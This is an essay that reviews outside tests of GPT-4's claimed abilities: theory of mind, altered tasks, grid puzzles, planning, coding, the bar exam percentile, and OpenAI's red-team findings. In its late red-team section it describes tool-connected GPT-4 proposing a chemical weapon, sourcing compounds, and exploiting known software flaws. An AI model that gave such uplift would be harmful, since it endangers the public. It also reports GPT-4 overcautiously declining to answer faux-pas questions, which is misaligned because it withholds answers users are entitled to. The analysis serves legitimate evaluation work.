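Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already found a way to test such claims. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in someone else's study and changed them slightly. One of the stories has the same characters, objects and events as Lee's. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about where John thinks the cat is, it gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

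A program could answer correctly by tracking what John has seen, which does not include Mark moving the cat, or by following the pattern of similar stories in its training data. Both methods give "basket", so a correct answer to the original story does not show which one the program used.

Ullman then turned the basket into a glass chest and the box into a transparent plastic one, and left the rest of the story alone. John can now see the cat through the plastic when he enters the room, so a program that tracks what he sees should answer "box", while one that repeats the remembered pattern would still answer "chest", where he left the cat. GPT-3.5 gave "chest" a probability of 94%. The story still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might mislead a hasty reader, but GPT-3.5 made the same error when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room.

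Shapira and colleagues gave stories of this kind to the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly on the ordinary stories, but 0% when the object was in plain view, either because the containers were transparent or because the object was on them instead of in them. It scored 83.3% when someone told the absent character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object and so knew where it was.

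The test had only 73 examples, divided among the ordinary stories and four kinds of alteration, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the scores of zero are unlikely to be due to chance, and Shapira and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the questions. Text-davinci-002, the older model that Nathan Labenz had used for comparison, did better than GPT-4 on three of the four alterations. It got 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on" in place of "in". GPT-4 seems to have learned the standard story so well that it gave the standard answer even when the alteration made that answer wrong.

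Language models' errors about transparent containers might have little to do with how they reason about beliefs. In another of Ullman's stories, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 answered that Sam believes it holds chocolate. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered this kind of story in small steps to find where language models go wrong. They concluded that the models often fail to make the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to a review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers removed many of the errors by spelling out such implications in the story. But this explanation does not cover the questions about the person who moved the object, and GPT-4 got almost a third of those wrong.

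### Comparing GPT-4 with people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of GPT-4 with people. In April 2023 the researchers gave the ChatGPT version of GPT-4 five kinds of test, each in 15 separate sessions, and gave each test to about 50 people. GPT-4 and most of the people made almost no errors on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining characters' behaviour in a set of "strange stories".

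Older test questions were probably in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also wrote new ones with the same logic but different details. GPT-4 did about as well on those. This rules out memory of the exact wording as the explanation for its success, but not memory of the general pattern.

GPT-4 did worse than people only on stories about a faux pas. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa visits and calls them horrible. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story did not give enough information, which the test scores as wrong. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

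A model that always answered "didn't know" would also have got a perfect score, so Strachan and colleagues wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, as did a new group of 900 people. They concluded that GPT-4 had been too cautious about committing to an answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements. The same caution may partly explain other low scores, such as GPT-4's 27% on a set of faux pas stories in the Shapira study, which was worse than the score of a program that always picks the most common answer.

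Strachan's team also gave GPT-4 and 757 people altered false-belief stories like Ullman's. GPT-4 did badly again, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. The argument from these stories had assumed that such changes would make no difference to anyone who understands beliefs. Since people understand beliefs and still failed, a model's failure on the same story is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the model doesn't understand them.

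So Bubeck had good reason to say that GPT-4's answers to this kind of question were hard to distinguish from an adult's. The further claim that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind needed evidence that it worked out what each character could see and know. Ten examples could provide that evidence only if some were stories where the usual answer is wrong.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

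In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied the same idea to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic and drawing. They changed a convention in each task but kept the reasoning the same. They tested the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and three other language models.

Their clearest example is addition. Ordinary arithmetic uses base ten, where a column carries over at ten. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries over at nine, so 35 + 26 = 62. Anyone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation. On 1,000 two-digit sums, GPT-4 got 100% right in base ten and 23.4% in base nine when it answered at once. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

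GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking it which number comes next in base nine, and it was right 90% of the time. It was also much better at adding in base eight (82.3% without step-by-step work) and base sixteen (63.0%), which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but much rarer. A general method of adding should not depend so much on how often a base appears in text.

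GPT-4 did worse on the altered versions across the whole set. These are some of its scores with the instruction to think step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 98.2% in base ten | 38.6% in base nine |
| Work out the result of a Python program | 73.5% with list positions numbered from 0 | 24.8% with positions numbered from 1 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% with the original premises | 82.7% with premises that contradict common sense |
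| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8% with the normal set-up | 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped |
| Find the missing card in the game SET | 100% with the normal rules | 61% with one rule inverted |
| Draw an object by writing code | 86% upright | 51% upside down |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess question. The programming result resembles one the Microsoft team had reported, in which GPT-4 was given functions that worked backwards but used them as if they were normal.

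The drawing test gives a success rate, which the unicorn experiment lacked. Wu and colleagues asked for 100 different objects, in a drawing language called Processing instead of TikZ, and people judged the results. GPT-4 scored 86% on upright objects, which is good evidence that Bubeck's unicorn was not a lucky exception and that a model trained on text could draw many things. When asked for upside-down drawings, GPT-4 often failed to turn the object over, or turned it over and drew it worse, and the unicorn was among the objects it struggled with. Together with the horn experiment, in which GPT-4 did find the head of a unicorn facing the other way, this suggests that the ability was real but inconsistent.

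How much these drops count against GPT-4 depends partly on how hard the researchers tried to help it. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score on base-nine addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this was still below its base-ten score, but someone who saw only the first figure would have badly underrated what the model could do with a little more help. The researchers also did not test people on the altered tasks. They expected that people would manage with enough time, which is plausible for base nine, but the result with the 757 volunteers is a reason to check.

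GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, and the models best at the normal versions tended to be best at the altered ones too. That fits a mixture of general skill and memorised procedure, in proportions that vary by task, and the researchers did not think GPT-4 relied on only one of them.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Changing a familiar task shows how much a model relies on the familiar version. Researchers can also test a model with puzzles that look like nothing in ordinary text. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her co-workers created 480 such puzzles and introduced them in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to remove the highest and lowest shapes.

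The designers made the puzzles easy for people and grouped them under 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 puzzles for each. A solver who has grasped a concept should get most of its 30 puzzles right. GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts.

That first test used a very plain prompt. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tried again with fuller instructions and a solved example, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its overall score was 33%, up from a range of 19% to 25% that depended on a setting that controls randomness. People, who also had three guesses at each puzzle, had scored 91%. A special-purpose program from an earlier competition had scored 52%.

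People saw pictures, while GPT-4 got rows of numbers in which each number stood for a colour. This could be a serious handicap, since a vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes one number in each of several rows. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave 48 very simple puzzles to GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. It solved about a quarter of them, compared with 69% for the text version and 95% for people. But GPT-4V also had trouble reading the grids, so its low score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

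Even allowing for the format, a gap this large contradicts a general claim of near-human performance. The Microsoft abstract made that claim only for a list of fields, most of which people write about constantly. Mitchell's results suggest that this limit mattered, since GPT-4 was much weaker at finding a new rule from three or four examples.

### Stacking blocks

The team's most negative finding, that GPT-4 was bad at planning, held up well. Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University led the main outside test. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, an old AI problem about rearranging a few coloured blocks. A hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The solver gets a starting arrangement and a goal and lists the moves between them, and a program checks whether the moves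 work.

GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem apiece, and 39 solved it. The researchers then disguised the words but kept the rules the same, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600. When they used random strings of letters and numbers instead, it solved none.

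Ordinary planning software does equally well with any words, because it uses only the rules. GPT-4 evidently relied on what it had learned about picking things up and putting them down. The comparison with people holds only for the plain version, because the people did not try the disguised one. Many would probably have struggled to remember when the "feast" action was allowed.

An early online reviewer of the Microsoft report suggested that GPT-4 might lack space to write out its working, rather than the ability to plan. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a similar idea by having the model write down the position of every block before and after each move. It solved 214 problems this way, compared with 206 when they gave it an example solution without this extra working. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 only a little here, although it had helped a lot with arithmetic.

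Correction helped much more. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, gave it the checking program's feedback on what was wrong with its plan, and let it retry each problem up to 15 times. It solved 41, after an average of about four rounds of feedback. This fits Bubeck's suspicion that the model needed some way to go back over its mistakes, although here a separate program found them. When the words were disguised, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 with the same help.

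Valmeekam and colleagues also complain that people tend to give an AI's plan the benefit of the doubt when it sounds plausible and nobody has to carry it out. This could easily apply to the stack of nine eggs, since GPT-4's fluent plans in the block experiments often failed when each step was checked.

### "Superhuman" coding and a rating of 392

Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" in the month of its release. That same month, OpenAI published a rating of 392 for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for timed programming contests, which put it below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, a site many people use to prepare for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

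Microsoft's result, that GPT-4 beat every human user on a mock Amazon interview, can still be true, because performance depends heavily on how hard the questions are. At the success rates OpenAI reported, a model would solve two easy problems in a row 57% of the time and two hard ones about once in 225 attempts. GPT-4 could therefore look excellent in an interview made up of standard questions but would look hopeless in a contest designed to separate strong programmers.

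Familiarity with the questions probably matters too. Interview practice sites reuse their questions, and people post solutions online, whereas contest organisers try to write new problems. GPT-4 also produces code in seconds, which helps in any comparison that rewards speed. The human comparison groups differed as well. Even people with low Codeforces ratings enter programming contests for fun, so the bottom 5% there may include some decent programmers.

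Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs in the altered version of Python for 53 problems where numbering from 1 makes the usual solution wrong. Its success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. That is a respectable score in an invented language, but a very good human programmer's success rate would probably not halve because of this change. The drop gives some idea of how much GPT-4 relied on familiarity with ordinary Python.

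Bubeck's claim is defensible if limited to routine programs, many of which GPT-4 could write faster than any person. This ability was important and commercially valuable, but OpenAI's own figures show that it did not extend to hard problems.

### Which GPT-4?

None of these researchers had access to the model the Microsoft team used. Shapira's and Wu's groups used the March 2023 snapshot, Mitchell's used the June snapshot, and Strachan's used ChatGPT. All these versions had been through OpenAI's safety training, so the Microsoft team's point that the public model was less powerful applies to them all.

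The unicorn drawings give some support for this. In a talk at MIT in spring 2023, Bubeck said he kept asking the model to draw a unicorn as OpenAI continued to train it. He said the drawings got better for a while, then got worse once OpenAI began training the model more for safety. This is one person's report about a few drawings, but he had used several versions of the model.

Many users also came to think the public model was getting worse. In July 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this. They compared the March and June snapshots and found the newer one much worse at recognising prime numbers and writing code that would run.

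Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people had misread the result. They distinguished what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). A model gets most of its capabilities from the long first stage of training, which a company doesn't repeat. Later training is cheap and frequent, and can bring out an ability or suppress it.

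The original study's prime-number test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 that were not, and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Both versions would list the possible divisors, then give an answer without doing the divisions. The newer version's usual answer had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the original test included only primes.

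The June version had started adding ordinary text around its code. The study counted these answers as failures because the whole reply would not run. It did not check whether the program itself was correct.

A worse unicorn could likewise mean that the later model had lost some of its ability to draw, or that it still had the ability but needed different instructions. Someone would have to try many prompts on both versions to tell which. OpenAI found that the further training left average exam scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the model did not lose knowledge in general but is little evidence about drawing. The early version never became public, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that OpenAI kept even its public snapshots available for only a few months.

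The difference in versions matters less for tests that ran the same snapshot on both the usual task and an altered one, as Wu's and Shapira's groups did. The public GPT-4 passed the ordinary cat story and failed the one with a glass chest, which shows that a model can pass the first without the general skill. That weakens the inference from Lee's test whichever version Lee had. But it doesn't show whether the 2022 model would also have failed the altered story, and nobody published an answer while that model was still running.

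### The same puzzles in 2025

Later models have scored higher than GPT-4 on these tests. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave Mitchell's grid puzzles to three models trained to reason at length before answering. The best, OpenAI's o3, solved 77% from the text version on its first try, while people working from pictures solved 73% on theirs. The earlier tests, in which GPT-4 scored 33% and people 91%, allowed three guesses. Companies have released much stronger models since.

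Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, but its rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. When o3 could use programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended. The same was true of about 7% of people's correct answers, though many of their explanations were too unclear to classify.

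The opposite happened when o3 was given the puzzles as pictures. It found the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%, so its score understated its ability.

The newer results show that low scores on these puzzles did not reflect a permanent limit of systems that learn from text. But o3's success is not evidence that the version of GPT-4 Bubeck tested three years earlier, in 2022, had the same ability.

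A modern model's success on the altered stories would also need careful interpretation, because the model may have been trained on the glass chest version as well as the original with the basket. Ullman's examples have been online since February 2023, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making life harder for future researchers, since companies might train new models on them.

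## The bar exam score and its disputed percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. People with early access had run the exam. Their raw score has held up well, but the comparison with human test takers has not, even though someone without access to GPT-4 could have made that comparison correctly.

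American law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz of Chicago-Kent and Michael Bommarito of Michigan State, had tested OpenAI's older models on the exam. Around the start of 2023 they reported that GPT-3.5 got about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and forecast that a model could pass within "0-18 months". GPT-4 had finished training some months earlier. OpenAI let them test it, working with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal software company. They posted their results the day after GPT-4's release, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

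Casetext was also a customer. Its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, so two of the four researchers worked for a company that was selling a GPT-4 product. In LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Arredondo, a Casetext co-founder, says the model heralds "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law". But the team put GPT-4's essays and the grades online for anyone to check.

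### How GPT-4 took the exam

The team used the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. It takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essays are worth 120 points, and the other 80 come from two longer tasks in which candidates write something like a legal memo from supplied documents. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

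Katz, Bommarito and colleagues say in the published version of their study, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), that they tested an alpha version of the model. For the multiple-choice part, they used a full-length practice exam of official past questions. Software sent GPT-4 each question, prompted it to rank its top three answers, and marked the results. The team ran the exam 18 times, varying the wording of the prompt and the randomness setting. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, compared with about 68% for people, 49.2% for ChatGPT and 25% for guessing. It did much better than people on contracts (88.1% against 70%) but worse on torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (64.9% against 71%).

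The essays and longer tasks came from the July 2022 exam. The team gave GPT-4 one part of a question at a time because this produced more detailed answers. This gave it only a small advantage over human candidates, who can also work through the parts one by one.

Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers together. They tried to be fairly strict, and compared GPT-4's work with good answers from real candidates, which state bars had published. They also showed samples to other people, whose grades were at least as high. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the longer tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8. GPT-4 still made errors, such as miscalculating each person's share of the property in an invalid trust.

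A grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, which gives 84 points for the essays and 56 for the longer tasks. With 157 points for multiple choice, the total is 297. OpenAI reports 298, and the extra point seems to come from a multiple-choice score of 158.

### Repeating the test

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, repeated the multiple-choice part in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He followed the team's method but used more settings and 50 runs instead of 18. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure, which confirmed the score of 158. The match also fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's later training hardly changed its average exam scores.

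Martínez then tried two new ways of prompting GPT-4. With only the words "Please answer the following question" before each question, it got 70.9% right, or about 150 points. With the best settings and several worked examples, it got 79.5%, or about 164 points. Katz and colleagues had described their result as the lower end of what GPT-4 could do, since they had used little prompting. More help did raise the score, as they expected, but the minimal prompt produced a score below theirs.

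Martínez was more critical of the essay grades. Official graders have a detailed guide to what each answer should contain. Their training includes grading the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them and checking that their grades agree. Katz and colleagues did not report using a grading guide, and their two main graders knew which answers were GPT-4's. It was also unclear what grades the published good answers had received. Examiners also adjust essay grades to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so 4.2 out of 6 could be worth more or less than 70% of the points on the real exam.

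Martínez was also suspicious because of OpenAI's results on other writing tests. On the AP English Literature exam, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence because a literature essay requires interpretation and style, while a bar essay mostly requires applying the right rules to the facts.

Errors in the essay grades probably don't affect the claim that GPT-4 passed. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed 112 of the remaining 200 to reach 270, and the graders gave it 140. By the team's conversion, an average grade of about 3.4 would have been enough. Martínez agrees that the grades would have to be wildly wrong to change the result. GPT-4's percentile is much more sensitive to such errors. If it had scored nine points lower on the written half, it would still have passed easily, but its percentile on that half among first-time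 candidates would have dropped from the 42nd to the 24th.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI cited score distributions for its other exams, but Martínez found nothing about the bar exam in any of them. The percentile likely came from a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the Katz study, which said that GPT-4's score was approaching the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles. Illinois used to publish them for its own, similar exam, and Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies the chart as Illinois's for February 2019.

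A score's percentile depends heavily on the month of the exam, because many people who take it in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. The state's recent pass rates were 43% in February and 68% in July. On the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February chart but only the 70th on the July chart. GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

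The July group also includes people retaking the exam, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only. There was no chart for them, so he assumed that their scores followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. He needed its average and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

First-time candidates average 143.8 on multiple choice. Doubling this to cover the written half gives an average total of 287.6. Martínez estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, since the share of people below a known score shows how wide the curve must be. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35.5 points. GPT-4's distance above the average, in standard deviations, is then:

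(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35.5 ≈ 0.29

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 was at roughly the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 beat 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, but 31 of those 62 had failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez gives this figure in his table of results but gives the 48th percentile in the abstract, probably because he took that number from a calculation for a round score of 300.

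| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile is the least reliable number here. To get it, Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half failed the whole exam. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since people can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. Counting those people as passing would probably raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat.

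Which of the four groups is the right comparison depends on the claim. The July candidates or the first-timers are a reasonable choice for the claim that GPT-4 beat most people taking the bar exam. Some headlines said that it beat 90% of lawyers, and for that claim the group should be people who passed. The February candidates are probably not the best choice for any claim.

The footnote mentioned that the percentile came from one chart, but OpenAI left this out when it put "top 10%" in the abstract of its report. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, said that GPT-4 had scored 75%, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile", without saying which test-takers it was being compared with. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* misreported the correction by giving the 48th percentile as GPT-4's position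 among first-time candidates, when Martínez had meant people who passed.

Katz and colleagues used early access to get a correct multiple-choice score before anyone else could. The mistake was in the choice of comparison group for the percentile. Anyone could have found it by looking at the July chart, but Martínez's criticism did not reach the news until May 2023.

OpenAI also put GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th percentile, but Martínez estimates that it was at about the 2nd among first-time candidates. Going from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd in one generation of models is still a large improvement.

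### The replies

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. They also pointed out that their draft was about the total score and gave the percentile only in a footnote.

Neither reason justifies using the February group. The July chart Martínez used was from 2018, also before the pandemic. To reach the 90th percentile on it, GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points, 22 more than it got. Making up the difference through higher essay grades would have required raising the average from 4.2 to almost 4.9 out of 6. The point about the footnote is fair, and it shifts much of the responsibility to OpenAI, which made the percentile prominent. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the criticism,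 a spokesperson referred it to an appendix that says Casetext and Stanford collaborators ran the exam, but who ran the exam does not explain the percentile.

### Whether a bar exam is a good test for a machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who later examined whether GPT-4 was getting worse, had a different objection. They argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that OpenAI may have tested the model on its training data, and that exams designed for people are the wrong test for it either way.

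The bar exam result holds up fairly well against the concern that GPT-4 saw the questions in training. OpenAI searched the training data for them and found no matches. The search could have missed reworded questions, which is a concern for the multiple-choice part because it used past questions that people could have discussed or paraphrased online. This is less of a concern for the essays, which came from July 2022, later than most of GPT-4's training data.

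OpenAI's results on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, also suggest that contamination doesn't always raise a score. The search flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4 got 64% of those right, compared with 84% of the others. There is no sign that contamination helped here, but the flagged questions may have been harder, so the results don't show that it never helps.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer, and is close to Emily Bender's complaint that nobody had shown what a bar exam measures in a language model. A model acquires and uses knowledge differently from people, so it may know the rules tested in the exam without having the wider abilities that people usually develop while studying law. Martínez adds that GPT-4 effectively takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because its weights retain so much of its training data.

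The two longer tasks are the best evidence against the idea that GPT-4 passed on memory alone. They are set in invented states and include all the law a candidate needs, with a warning that a familiar-looking case may differ from the real one. One asked whether a court in the state of Franklin could annul a marriage and divide the couple's property. GPT-4 correctly answered that the court could annul the marriage but had no power over property in another state, while ChatGPT answered that it could do both. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to find these tasks harder than the essays, and were somewhat surprised by how well it did. But there were only two such tasks, and the evidence depends on the same disputed grading.

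Percentiles have a further problem on this exam, because candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares the candidates to people who must run a seven-minute mile to join the military. These people may not train to go any faster, so their times do not show how fast they could run. GPT-4's percentile likewise compares it with people who were mostly trying to pass.

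Models have become much stronger since GPT-4, but a higher bar exam score would not show how well they do a lawyer's job. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (Reiter, 2025) cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and colleagues, who found that the abilities that would matter most in legal work are also the hardest to measure. For example, two good lawyers may disagree about whether a client should settle a case, so a model's advice can't be checked against an answer key as a multiple-choice answer can.

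## OpenAI's expert red team on weapons, hacking and propaganda

OpenAI's red teamers had to judge how much harm other people, often with much less training, could do with GPT-4's answers, and they had no pass mark to judge against, as the bar exam does. They found many faults that OpenAI could then work on. They had much less evidence about how far GPT-4 would help a criminal or a terrorist. Researchers have since tested some of the red teamers' judgments in studies with control groups.

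### What OpenAI asked the experts to do

OpenAI's staff started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had experts test those, and adjusted the plan as results came in. The experts used both GPT-4-early and versions with some of the safety measures, so OpenAI could see which problems remained.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes this work as qualitative. For hate speech and for advice on self-harm or crime, OpenAI's staff also measured how often the model produced bad answers. The card gives no such rates for the experts' conclusions about weapons, hacking and propaganda.

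OpenAI admitted that it had cherry-picked its examples, and it thought its narrow choice of testers had probably influenced how they interpreted the risks. It also said that the weapons testers assessed what the model could do, but not how likely anyone was to use it to develop a weapon. Even a correct finding about the model's abilities therefore doesn't establish how great the danger is.

### Weapons

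The experts tested GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that the research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases several hours less with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts could understand. It thought people without formal scientific training would benefit most.

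OpenAI was right to compare GPT-4 with a search engine, because uplift depends on what people could already do. But it doesn't say how many questions the experts asked, who did the searching or how large the typical saving was. "Some cases" could mean two questions or most of them. If the same person researched a question with both tools, the second attempt would have been easier regardless of the tool.

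But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and some were impractical or contained errors that could delay or ruin an attempt. It repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, which made it less reliable when an expert asked for instructions with many steps. The time savings probably came mostly from looking up facts and the errors mostly from requests for procedures, but OpenAI does not break the results down. OpenAI also points out that an attacker would need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get.

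Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, gave the most alarming public account. He told Murgia that he had connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and that the model had proposed a possible chemical weapon and found a place to make the compound. White expected GPT-4 to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

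Murgia calls the compound an entirely new nerve agent, but OpenAI says that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. These statements may be compatible, since suggesting a compound is much easier than showing that it can be made and would work. The extra software also matters. In a similar but harmless demonstration that OpenAI describes, a tester asked GPT-4 to find a substitute for a leukaemia drug. The tester had connected the model to programs that searched the literature, looked up molecules, proposed modified compounds and checked whether a supplier sold them, and GPT-4 used these to find chemicals that the tester could buy.

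One of the programs proposed the chemical modifications, while GPT-4 chose which program to use next and what input to give it. That ability is useful and worrying, but an expert had chosen and connected the tools. When the tester ordered a compound, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, then delivered to the tester's home anyway. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made an exception for someone it knew to be a university researcher, so a stranger might not have received the compound.

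White and the other testers Murgia interviewed worried about the risks of connecting such models to outside sources of knowledge. Shortly after GPT-4's release, OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to book travel. OpenAI said it had tested the plug-ins before releasing them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team, wanted much more robust evaluations before AI got this kind of access. Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, argued that testing had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use. She proposed a public register of incidents, like those for consumer fraud.

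### Hacking

Hacking is easier to judge than weapons research because a tester can run the code. The experts found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws if the program was short enough for it to read at once. It was poor at writing code to exploit flaws. It was no better than existing tools at scouting or moving through a network, and worse than them at finding new flaws.

GPT-4 was more useful for deceiving people. Given background on a target, it could draft a convincing fraudulent email, and one expert used it to write such emails to a company's employees. But it struggled to find targets or use recent information about them.

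OpenAI said GPT-4's hacking ability was not vastly superior to that of earlier models. Lauren Kahn, who examined possible cyberattacks on military systems, sounded more surprised and told Murgia she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". Both reactions could be accurate, because a detailed guide can impress someone who expected a vague one even if an experienced attacker would learn nothing from it.

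Later research suggests that the experts were right about GPT-4's ability to find flaws but may have underrated its ability to exploit them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 tools, including web search and a terminal, and tested it on 15 publicly known flaws. With the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13, while GPT-3.5 and two standard scanning programs exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one.

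Fang's team used a later version of GPT-4 and tested it on only 15 flaws. The model could also search the web, where people sometimes publish working attacks on known flaws. Still, going from poor performance to 13 out of 15 is a large change, and much of it may come from elicitation. A model that can run its code, see an error and try again has a big advantage over one that only answers questions in a chat window.

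### Propaganda

OpenAI took the red team's results on propaganda to mean that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", particularly when a person edited its text. It could write plausible campaign plans and tailor messages to a person when given details about them. Hallucinations made it less useful where the facts had to be right.

OpenAI published no experiment comparing GPT-4's propaganda with that of human propagandists. A proper test would show people articles by both, without saying which was which, and measure whether their opinions changed. The system card instead cites earlier research in which GPT-3's arguments on political issues were nearly as persuasive as those written by people, and OpenAI infers from this that GPT-4 should be better.

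The reasoning was sound, since the claim about a human editor was already plausible for GPT-3, a much weaker model. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 8,221 Americans. The share who agreed with the propagandists' claims was 24.4% among people who read no article, 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's propaganda and 47.4% among those who read real foreign propaganda. When a person improved the instructions or picked out the best articles, GPT-3's propaganda was as persuasive as the real propaganda.

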